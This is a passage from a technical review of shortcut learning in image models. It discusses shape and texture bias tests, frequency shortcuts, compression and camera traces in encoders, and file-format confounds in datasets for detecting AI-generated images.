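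Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. It presents each cue in as pure a form as possible. If $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the model's ranking of all labels for image $i$, the model's sensitivity to a cue over $N$ images is

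$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label counts 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the texture and shape sensitivities. For the baseline ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Reporting the two sensitivities separately is a clear improvement. Texture preference is harder to interpret because the two sensitivities are measured on different classes, and choosing easier shape classes would make the same network appear to rely more on shape.

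### Removing one cue at a time

A forced choice between two cues also leaves open how much a model needs either of them. Burgert and colleagues therefore used suppression tests. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
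- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the pictures after seeing each for 200 milliseconds, this time by clicking on written category names. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the people and models kept. The ViT models are vision transformers, which relate all parts of the picture to one another from the first layer.

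| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

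Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. They attribute a large reduction in this reliance to better training, since the two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture. The CLIP model, trained on images paired with text, came closest to people.

Comparisons between columns need care because the alterations are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that bilateral filtering left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would therefore do worse after the shuffling than after the filtering. Pfungst had the same problem with the small blinders, which let the horse see part of the cue. Shuffling also creates new straight edges between tiles, and some modern training recipes include similar disruptions, which could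 help a network tolerate them. Comparing people with models within a column is safer because both saw the same pictures.

The 2018 and 2025 conclusions are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with *global* shape, and they counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues reserve "texture" for repeated patterns and fine surface detail, so they would class some of what Geirhos and colleagues called texture as local shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy when a 3×3 shuffle broke up the global shape. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that relies heavily on structures smaller than the whole object.

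### Preference and dependence

Even with agreed definitions, the two methods can give different answers about the same model. Suppose a model chooses between classes A and B by the sign of

$$E = 2t + s$$

where $t$ and $s$ stand for texture and shape. Each is $+1$ if the cue points to A, $-1$ if it points to B and $0$ if the cue is missing. For an ordinary picture of A, $E = 3$. Without texture $E = 1$, and without shape $E = 2$, so the model answers A in all three cases and loses no accuracy. If the shape points to A and the texture to B, $E = -1$ and the model answers B. Its shape bias is 0%, yet it does not need texture to classify ordinary pictures.

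A cue-conflict test is therefore better for predicting what will happen when a new setting makes texture misleading, as when someone wears a zebra-striped coat. A suppression test is better when texture is missing or faint, as in a blurred picture.

Suppression tests can also be used on images for which merging two categories by style transfer would make little sense. Burgert and colleagues applied theirs to ResNet-50 networks trained on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite pictures. The networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape. Those for medical images depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none, and those for aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture. The aerial and satellite result would make sense if fields and residential areas differ more in texture than in outline.

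### Can a prompt change what a model looks at?

Vision-language models combine an image encoder with a large language model, so users can ask about images in text. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a wide range of these models on the original cue-conflict images, giving them a list of the 16 categories. Most had a shape bias between 52.9% and 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's 22% but below the 96% measured in humans. Much of the difference from ResNet-50 was already present in the encoders. CLIP ViT-L/14, which many of the models used, scored about 60% by itself, and adding the language model changed shape bias by −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points.

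Prompts could shift the preference. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72% across prompts that asked for the shape or the texture, including some that another language model had found through an automatic search. The share of images for which it named one of the two cues changed little. It was easier to push models towards texture than further towards shape. The search used the test images, so the results don't show how well the prompts it found would work on new images. Instructions also have a limited effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and report the texture, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%.

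*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4 families, on seven other cue conflicts. The closest to shape against texture uses a hybrid image that takes its low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes in brightness, from one picture and its high frequencies, or fine detail, from another. The match is imperfect because sharp outlines also contain high frequencies. People chose the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time, though this figure probably depends on how large the image appears to the viewer. No model chose it more than 61.0% of the time, and the Gemma-4 models chose the high-frequency object more often.

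Prompting steered the models more reliably by position than by spatial frequency. When asked about the left or right half of an image, the four models the team tried to steer picked the correct object almost every time. When asked for the low-frequency object, they chose it in only 56.5% to 67.5% of cases, and for the high-frequency object in 47.9% to 66.7%. Linear probes suggest that prompts may have had less effect on frequency because the models encode the objects in the two frequency bands poorly. At the best layer, probes identified those objects with at most 72% accuracy, compared with 96% to 99% for the objects in the two halves.

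However, with 32 extra trained input vectors for the image encoder and no changes to the model itself, both models tested could be made to choose either object. When steered toward the low-frequency object, they chose it about 99% of the time. When steered toward the high-frequency object, one model chose it 87.4% of the time and the other 98.7%. A model may therefore be able to use cues that it doesn't favor by default or even when instructed to.

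### Frequency shortcuts

Low and high frequencies are broad bands, and a network may need only a few frequencies scattered across them. A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for such sets in four steps:

1. Remove one frequency from the images of a class and record how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, rises.
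2. Repeat this for every frequency, and keep the 5% whose removal raises the loss most.
3. Filter all test images, including those of other classes, so that only these frequencies remain.
4. Measure how many images of the class the network still recognises, and how many images of other classes it now assigns to it.

Researchers infer a shortcut if a model still recognises a high share of a class's images from that class's frequencies alone, and also assigns the class to a high share of other images filtered the same way. A ResNet18 trained on ten ImageNet classes recognised 80% of zebras from the zebra frequencies alone. It also labelled 11.8% of the other images "zebra" after the same filtering, up from 0.2% before. For container ships, it recognised 54% after filtering and mislabelled 18.9% of the other images as container ships.

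The second rate is a useful check because it shows that the filter can make the network classify other things as zebras. But it doesn't rule out that the network falls back on one class whenever a picture is badly degraded, which would raise both rates for that class. Filtering with a random 5% of frequencies would help show whether this is happening.

The frequencies a network uses as a shortcut need not correspond to texture. After training that included stylised pictures to counter reliance on texture, the zebra shortcut largely disappeared, but the network acquired one for Siamese cats. On images filtered to keep only the cat frequencies, it recognised 98% of the Siamese cats and labelled 54.7% of the other images as Siamese cats. Wang and colleagues attribute the cat shortcut to shape.

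They also tested the original network on a person in zebra-patterned clothes, which it classified as a zebra with 99.8% confidence, and on a horse, which it classified as an ox. The first result is good evidence that the pattern can be enough to produce a zebra classification. The horse result is weaker evidence that the network did not use shape, since "horse" was not among its ten classes and an ox is a reasonable second choice.

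Testing frequencies one at a time is slow and can miss sets that matter only in combination. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) divided the spectrum into large blocks and tried many random combinations. They kept the combinations that gave the lowest loss for each class, then repeated the search within them using smaller blocks. Each of the six rounds kept 60% of the blocks, leaving $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the frequencies. The search took 9.2 days for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with an estimated 354 days for the older one-at-a-time method.

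It found small sufficient sets in both CNNs and transformers. The models recognized classes with such sets well in new test images that kept most of their texture, but poorly in sketches, cartoons and other renditions. So what this literature calls a "frequency shortcut" is not always a shortcut in the stricter sense, a rule that fails on new data. Whether it fails depends on how the new images differ from the training images.

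### When texture is the intended feature

Most of this research uses everyday objects, which seem natural to recognise by shape. In other tasks, designers want the model to use texture. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied several of these tasks, including classifying fabrics, types of ground and tissue under a microscope, and detecting AI-generated images. They split each picture into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and removed the frequencies step by step, starting with the lowest. At each step they trained a new network on the filtered pictures and tested it on pictures filtered in the same way.

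Removing some of the lowest frequencies made the networks more accurate, by up to 10% on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. The gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny object photographs. Without this filtering, the networks had evidently not fully used the finer detail. Şirin and colleagues attribute this to low-frequency background cues, such as shading and camera effects, which are easier to learn.

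The gain was larger under artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies. Fog cut the accuracy of the unfiltered networks by as much as 70%, and removing low frequencies improved accuracy on foggy pictures by up to 40%. Part of this improvement is expected because the filter removes much of the fog along with the cue. Blur, which damages high frequencies, hardly affected the unfiltered networks, but some of the filtered ones lost accuracy because they relied on the detail that blur destroys.

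In these tasks, fine texture is the intended feature and the suspect cues are gradual changes in brightness, so neither texture nor high-frequency detail is inherently a shortcut. Training a network to favour shape, as with Stylized-ImageNet, could remove the texture information that a pathologist's classifier needs.

Şirin and colleagues also measured which frequencies the trained networks used by removing one group at a time from the test pictures only. Accuracy fell most for a few of the lowest-frequency groups. This is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, because low frequencies make up most of the variation in a picture, so removing them changes it more than removing an equal number of high frequencies.

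The effect also appears outside texture tasks and in large networks. Şirin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of everyday things in four kinds of setting, such as grass or water, and tested them on photographs from a different one. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy by 8% in one such test and 4% in another. Large pretrained models, including some made for tissue images, could also show the low-frequency shortcut. Some were less accurate than a small network trained from scratch on filtered pictures.

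## Can models use traces of compression, resizing and cameras?

The fine detail in a digital picture comes partly from the scene and partly from the camera and software that produced the file. People rarely notice what the camera and software add, but networks can detect it. For example, if pictures of one class tend to be more heavily compressed than the rest, a network can use the compression to predict the class.

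### How the traces arise

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mix of 64 wave patterns. It divides the strength $c$ of each pattern by a step size $q$ and rounds the result, so the strength after decoding is

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

Lower quality settings use larger steps. The decoded strengths cluster at multiples of $q$, and faint seams can appear along the 8×8 grid. JPEG can also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which is called chroma subsampling. PNG stores pixels exactly, so a JPEG photograph saved again as a PNG keeps its JPEG traces.

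Resizing software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. The interpolation method sets the weights, which repeat at regular intervals, and so does the similarity they create between neighbouring pixels. Sharpening exaggerates edges and can leave thin halos around them.

The camera leaves its own traces in the image. Most sensors measure only one colour at each point, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring points, which creates another repeating pattern. Noise becomes stronger at high ISO settings, which amplify the sensor's signal. Lenses bend different wavelengths by different amounts (chromatic aberration), which causes coloured fringes towards the corners of the picture. Cameras also write their settings into the file as text called Exif tags, but an image model receives only the pixels.

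### A network that located patches on the lens

Chromatic aberration undermined a task that researchers had designed to teach a network about objects. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) trained a network on pairs of neighbouring 96×96-pixel patches from a photograph to predict which of eight positions one patch had relative to the other. The researchers expected the task to require recognising objects and their parts, so the network would learn useful features without labels.

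Doersch and colleagues had anticipated some shortcuts. They left a gap of 48 pixels between the patches so that the network could not match textures across the border, and shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels to disrupt long lines. However, some lenses shrink one colour channel, usually green, towards the centre of the picture relative to the others. The offset between green and magenta therefore indicates where on the lens a patch came from, and a network that can locate both patches can easily work out their relative position.

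They noticed the problem when the network matched patches from the same part of the frame regardless of content. To confirm it, they trained a new network to predict a patch's absolute coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green–magenta component of every pixel's colour by multiplying it by

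$$B = I - \frac{a^\top a}{a a^\top}, \qquad a = [-1,\ 2,\ -1]$$

People can hardly see this change, but it raised the error from 0.255 to 0.321. The remaining advantage over guessing may not come from the lens, since sky is usually at the top of an image and picking the best tenth of images makes any predictor look better. The rise in error is better evidence that the model used traces of the lens, because both figures involve that selection.

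Replacing two of the three colour channels with noise worked about as well as removing the green–magenta component. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposed a milder fix that blurs the colour channels but keeps the brightness sharp.

### Camera settings in frozen encoders

The patch puzzle directly rewarded the network for working out where in the lens's view each patch came from. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary pretrained encoders also retain traces of how a picture was taken and processed. An encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. The study covered 47 encoders, with no further training. Some had learned from ImageNet labels, some from pictures alone, and some, such as CLIP, from pictures with captions.

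The team processed each picture with a randomly chosen setting and trained a linear probe to predict that setting from the embedding. Because the settings were random, the picture's content could not help the probe. With some of the vision-language encoders, the probe was more than 80% accurate for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% by chance, respectively. Accuracy was generally lowest with encoders trained on pictures alone. The interpolation method was the hardest setting to predict.

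Camera settings often depend on the subject, as when someone photographs birds with a long lens, and researchers can't randomise the settings of existing photographs. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with Exif tags and therefore masked the central 90% of each picture. This mask reduced the encoders' accuracy at recognising ImageNet objects almost to chance. They also used different photographers for training and testing. With most vision-language encoders, a probe could still tell smartphones from other cameras with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Smartphone photographs are newer on average, though, so some of this accuracy could come from changes in how Flickr processed its files.

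These probes show that the encoders encode the traces. To find out whether the traces affect classification, the team gave each ImageNet test picture a label based on its ten nearest neighbours among the training embeddings. They compared two arrangements with a baseline in which all pictures had the same processing:

- In the "pos-same" arrangement, the test picture shares its processing with training pictures of its own class, while all other training pictures have a different setting.
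- In the "neg-same" arrangement, the test picture shares its processing with training pictures of the wrong classes, while those of its own class have a different setting.

If the traces had no effect on similarity, accuracy would be the same in the pos-same and neg-same arrangements. JPEG compression made the largest difference, followed by sharpening and resizing, and vision-language encoders were the most sensitive. For one picture, four of the ten nearest neighbours were of the right class at baseline, compared with eight in the pos-same arrangement and two in the neg-same arrangement.

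An ordinary robustness test, in which every training picture has one setting and the test picture has another, would have missed most of this effect. Accuracy in that test was usually only slightly below the baseline. The mismatch affects all the candidates alike, so none gains an advantage. The pos-same and neg-same arrangements are artificial extremes, since the team chose the processing of the training pictures separately for each test picture.

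To test for camera traces, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes, each with a smartphone and an older digital camera. They used one photograph as a query and checked whether its partner from the other camera was the most similar picture in a database, according to each encoder. Depending on the condition, the other pictures in the database came from the query's type of camera or the partner's. All the encoders found the partner more often when the other pictures came from the partner's type. One encoder that was nearly perfect in that condition fell below 85% when they came from the query's type, because they were sometimes more similar to the query than its partner was.

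Pairing the photographs keeps the subject constant, so subject matter can't explain the result. However, the cameras set exposure and white balance automatically, so the cue could still be a visible difference in colour.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos and colleagues tested their suspicion that vision-language encoders are more sensitive because their training rarely includes strong augmentation. They trained a CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur. These augmentations greatly reduced both the encoding of processing settings and their effect on classification. A lack of augmentation can't be the full explanation, because SigLIP, another vision-language model, encodes less of this information despite being trained without heavy augmentation.

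### Do correlations in the training data cause the sensitivity?

Several of the same researchers proposed a more specific cause. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that encoders become sensitive to processing and camera traces because those traces help to predict the labels or captions in their training data. They used three measures:

- Metadata prediction (MP) is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts a processing or camera setting. It measures encoding.
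- Semantic prediction (SP) is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on ordinary ImageNet classes.
- Semantic prediction distraction (SPD) is the gap between the two arrangements in the earlier experiments. For processing it is $|A_{\text{pos-same}} - A_{\text{neg-same}}|$, where $A$ is classification accuracy. For cameras it is $|R_{\text{same}} - R_{\text{diff}}|$, where $R$ is the share of queries for which the partner ranks first.

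SPD comes closest to measuring dependence on these traces, but only for decisions based on similarity between embeddings. A classifier trained on the same embeddings might rely less on the traces.

Stojnić and colleagues first measured how strongly JPEG settings go with classes in two versions of ImageNet, using Cramér's V. For $n$ pictures in $r$ classes with $k$ settings,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\ k-1)}}$$

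Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the number of pictures in each combination of class and setting is from the number expected if class and setting were unrelated. V is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k had consistently higher MP and SPD.

Both values are small, and chance could account for part of them. Even if class and setting are unrelated, the expected value of $V^2$ is about $(r-1)/n$ for $r$ classes and $n$ pictures, when there are more classes than settings. Chance alone would therefore give a V of about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k, with 1.28 million pictures, and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, with about 14 million pictures in 21,800 classes. Subtracting the chance part of $V^2$ leaves V at roughly 0.04 and 0.05, so ImageNet-21k still has the stronger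 association. But the two datasets differ in size and variety, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

The team therefore created the correlation themselves. They defined 22 JPEG labels by combining 11 quality levels with two kinds of chroma subsampling, and randomly assigned one label to each ImageNet-1k class. They compressed each training picture using the settings for its class's label with probability $p_i$, and those for a random label otherwise. This makes V roughly equal to $p_i$, so V is about 0.8 when $p_i$ is 80%. About 45 classes share each label, so even at $p_i = 100\%$ the compression only narrows down the possible classes.

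They then trained a new ResNet-50 at each of several values of $p_i$. At $p_i = 0$, the probe's accuracy on JPEG settings was close to chance. It rose as the correlation became stronger, and so did the probe's accuracy on resizing, camera make and aperture, which the team had not linked to the classes. SPD also rose. On the original test pictures, SP hardly changed for weak correlations but dropped significantly for strong ones. Accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link between class and compression as the training pictures, so the networks had learned a shortcut in the strict sense.

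The $p_i = 0$ network encoded less JPEG information than one trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as evidence that the original dataset's weak correlations matter. But random recompression also makes compression more varied within each class, which could reduce the network's sensitivity to it, as augmentation does. The steady increase in encoded JPEG information as $p_i$ rises from 0 is stronger evidence, because the team recompressed the images in all those training sets.

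All the networks encoded the trace strongly in their early layers. In the deeper layers, the probe's accuracy fell for the network trained on the original ImageNet but kept rising for a network trained with a strong correlation.

#### Camera settings and captions

Web pictures have no such neat classes, so the team grouped the captions of LAION, a very large collection of captioned web pictures, into 6,238 topics. About 40 million of the pictures had Exif tags. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, for instance. The researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each and trained CLIP-style models on them:

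- The baseline subset was a random sample, with a V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings.
- For the stronger subset, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396.
- For the weaker subset, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

Training on the stronger subset consistently raised SPD, and training on the weaker one usually lowered it. SP was best after training on the weaker subset and worst after the stronger one. MP showed no clear pattern. Selecting the subsets also changed the mix of pictures, which might itself affect SP, so this experiment is less well controlled than the one with JPEG labels.

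#### Reducing the sensitivity

The team tried two remedies on encoders trained with natural correlations. The first was to add colour changes, greyscale and blur during training. The second was to add a linear layer to a finished encoder and train it against a classifier that predicted the JPEG setting from the layer's output. They trained the layer to keep each embedding close to the original, push apart embeddings with the same JPEG setting, and make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k.

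| | Chance | No remedy | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP, JPEG | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| MP, resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| MP, camera make | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| SP | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| SPD, JPEG | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| SPD, resizing | – | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| SPD, camera | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

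Both remedies together nearly eliminated the JPEG distraction, although a probe could still predict the JPEG setting better than chance. An encoder can thus keep a trace that has little effect on which pictures it treats as similar. The linear layer also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras, although its training involved only JPEG settings. It lowered this network's SP by 1.0 percentage point but maintained or slightly improved SP for the large pretrained encoders.

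Augmentation also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. These gains may not come from lower sensitivity to traces, since training on greyscale pictures should help with sketches anyway.

### When the trace is the intended feature

Processing traces are a distraction for most tasks, but a detector of AI-generated pictures is supposed to find the low-level traces left by the generator, because the pictured scene may look entirely real. Those traces are hard to separate from other differences between the real and generated pictures in a dataset, such as file format or size.

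Image generators leave traces in their pictures. Zheng, Lin and colleagues, in *Breaking Semantic Artifacts for Generalized AI-generated Image Detection*, subtracted a denoised copy from each picture and averaged the frequency spectra of what was left over 1,000 pictures from each source. The spectra of several generators had regular peaks, which come from upsampling, the step that enlarges a small internal grid into a full picture. Sets of real photographs also had distinctive spectra, and generators trained on them reproduced some of their features. A generated picture can therefore contain traces like those that cameras and processing left in the generator's training data.

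Classifiers can find differences between real and generated pictures in very small regions. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), You, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to separate ImageNet photographs from pictures by U-ViT-H/2, a generator trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 99.95% on whole pictures and 99.78% on the central 16×16 pixels alone. Classifiers trained to separate two sets of pictures from the same generator reached only 50.1% to 50.8%.

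This same-source control shows that the procedure doesn't find differences where there are none. It doesn't show whether the difference between photographs and generated pictures comes from the generator or from the photographs' earlier compression and resizing. You et al. wanted to know how closely a generator matches its training data, and for that purpose failing to reproduce JPEG traces is a real error. But a generated picture acquires JPEG traces once someone saves it as a JPEG, so a detector that relies on their absence would fail.

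Their comparison of two generators, U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2, is better evidence of traces specific to a generator. The ResNet-50 distinguished the two generators' images with 99.66% accuracy, and the history of the photographs can't explain this result because neither set contained photographs. Accuracy was much lower, at 57.4% to 74.9%, when classifiers had to distinguish images from the smallest and largest models of a single family, EDM2.

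### Fake or JPEG?

Many detection datasets pair JPEG photographs with generated pictures in PNG format. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found this difference in all six datasets it examined, although most of the JPEG photographs in one had been re-saved as PNGs. Most of the datasets also had photographs of many sizes but generated pictures of only a few fixed sizes. GenImage, one of the six, combines ImageNet photographs, mostly at JPEG quality 96, with uncompressed pictures from eight generators.

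Grommelt and colleagues first compressed the generated test pictures, and ResNet-50 detectors trained on GenImage increasingly classified them as real. The detectors may have treated JPEG traces as a sign of a real photograph, or compression may simply have destroyed the generator's traces. To distinguish these explanations, the team compressed real photographs, which have no generator traces to lose. A detector trained on Midjourney pictures correctly classified 80.45% of face photographs as real when they were uncompressed, 94.84% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Strong compression might also remove natural detail that the detector had mistaken for a generator's trace, but that is a less likely explanation for the jump at quality 95, where little detail is lost.

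Detectors can also use a picture's original size as a cue. ResNet-50 detectors resize every picture to 224×224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the original size. After removing the difference in compression, Grommelt and colleagues found that several detectors made more errors on real photographs close in size to the generated pictures from training. For example, a detector trained on 128×128 pictures from the generator BigGAN did worst on very small photographs.

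They then trained new detectors on photographs and generated pictures of similar size and the same compression, with equal numbers of each kind in every ImageNet class. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. Average accuracy across generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer. Part of the gain may come from changes in testing, since the team also cropped the test pictures differently and compressed the PNG files.

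Accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion pictures were tested on pictures from Wukong, another generator with 512×512 output. The original detectors had probably benefited from the matching size.

Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained with strong JPEG correlations detected generated pictures better than one trained on the original ImageNet, which averaged 57.3%. They conclude that sensitivity to low-level traces helps detection, but the JPEG-sensitive networks may have done better partly by telling file formats apart. The study followed an earlier test set-up by Ojha and colleagues, whose dataset Grommelt and colleagues list among those with JPEG photographs and PNG generated pictures.

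### Making the real and generated pictures match

Real and generated images can still differ in compression when they all share one format. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, all 1024×1024 JPEGs. The real and generated images used different JPEG step sizes, so a program could separate them perfectly by reading the file headers.

Compressing both the photographs and the generated pictures again can create a new cue. In the data for *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the photographs were in WebP, another compressed format, and the generated pictures were in JPEG. Converting the generated pictures to WebP would leave traces of their original 8×8 JPEG grid, so saving everything as JPEG would align a new grid with an old one only in the generated pictures. Grommelt and colleagues point out that random JPEG compression during training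 has a similar flaw, because it compresses the photographs a second time but the generated pictures only once.

Using only PNG files doesn't guarantee that images are free of JPEG traces either. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) retrained its detector on PNG files only and found consistently high accuracy on PNG and on JPEG at qualities 95 and 75. This is good evidence that the detector doesn't need a difference in format at test time. But the real photographs could still contain older JPEG traces if their publishers had converted them from JPEG.

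Another approach is to make the generated pictures from the real ones. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, use the fact that a latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, works on a compressed description of a picture and then converts it into pixels with a decoder $D$. They passed each real photograph $x$ through the matching encoder $E$ and the decoder, without generating anything new:

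$$x' = D(E(x))$$

The copy $x'$ has the same subject, size and proportions as the photograph $x$, but it also has the decoder's traces. A detector that learns to separate $x$ from $x'$ should therefore recognise any picture that the decoder produces. An earlier detector trained on small generated pictures and photographs that were mostly larger. Its training procedure enlarged pieces of the generated pictures but shrank many pieces of the photographs, and its predictions for the same picture changed with the resolution at which it was saved.

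The copies may still differ from the photographs in their compression traces, since the decoder could blur the JPEG traces or reproduce them imperfectly. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) combines copies from several sources, because copies from a single decoder contain only some of the traces that other generators leave.

Even a detector that has learned a generator's traces may not transfer to new scenes. Zheng and colleagues trained one on real and generated images of bedrooms and tested it on churches. It classified every generated church as real, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet its average precision was 99.9%, because the generated churches nearly always scored higher than the real ones, though still below the cut-off for "generated". A detector can therefore rank images almost perfectly and still have an accuracy of 50%, like the one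 Model and Shamir found across benchmarks.

### Bias or lack of robustness?

Compression can make a detector worse even if its training data had no confound, simply by erasing the generator's traces. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, propose a way to distinguish this lack of robustness from a bias towards one class. If $C(x)$ is the detector's estimated probability that picture $x$ is AI-generated, and $T(x)$ is the picture after compression or some other change, the score shift is

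$$\Delta(x) = C(T(x)) - C(x)$$

Ricker and colleagues average the shift in the detector's scores separately over real and generated pictures. If the change only makes the detector less certain, scores should fall for generated pictures and rise by about the same amount for real ones, so the two averages cancel out. If the averages don't cancel out, the researchers conclude that the detector is biased.

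They checked the method on three detectors with known training data. The table shows the average shift across JPEG quality levels.

| Training pictures | Shift for real pictures | Shift for generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random JPEG compression of both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Compressed real, uncompressed generated | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Uncompressed real, compressed generated | +0.624 | +0.252 |

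Compression shifted predictions for both classes towards the label associated with compression in training. Ricker and colleagues then tested how six published detectors responded to JPEG, WebP, enlargement, shrinking, rotation and greyscale, and found that none was completely unbiased. JPEG compression pushed the scores of one detector, AIDE, towards "real" but improved its average accuracy on the main test set, so a standard robustness test would have made it look better under compression.

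The cancellation rule can also flag a detector that has learned no confound. Suppose a detector responds only to a generator's trace and labels a picture "real" when the trace is absent. Compression that erases the trace would lower the scores of generated pictures and leave those of real pictures unchanged, so the averages would not cancel. The shift for real pictures is easier to interpret because they have no generator's trace to erase, which is also why Grommelt and colleagues compressed real faces.

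Correcting for file format doesn't always overturn earlier results. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined detectors that need no training on generated pictures. One seemed to improve when the test pictures were compressed, mainly because the real pictures were already JPEGs and the generated ones were PNGs. Correcting for this difference didn't change how the detectors ranked. Stronger compression still helped with BigGAN pictures, raising one detector's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random generated picture above a random real one) from 0.879 to 0.979. The paper attributes this to how BigGAN's small, enlarged pictures respond to compression.

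## Why does training favour low-level cues?

Part of the answer lies in what training minimises. For a task with two classes, coded as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a network gives each picture $x$ a score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is its answer. Developers usually adjust the network to lower its average cross-entropy loss over the $n$ training pictures:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\right)$$

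The margin $y_i f(x_i)$ is positive when the answer is right, and the loss falls as the margin grows. The loss formula contains nothing about objects, so any cue that is correlated with the label can lower the loss. If two cues predict the label equally well in the training data, which one the network relies on depends on its design, its random starting weights and gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

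### Which cue wins when several are equally valid?

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several cues fit the labels perfectly. One set used small pictures of simple shapes in three classes. Each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so a network could use any of the four to classify the pictures. The test pictures combined the cues in every possible way, and the team scored the network's answers against each cue. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

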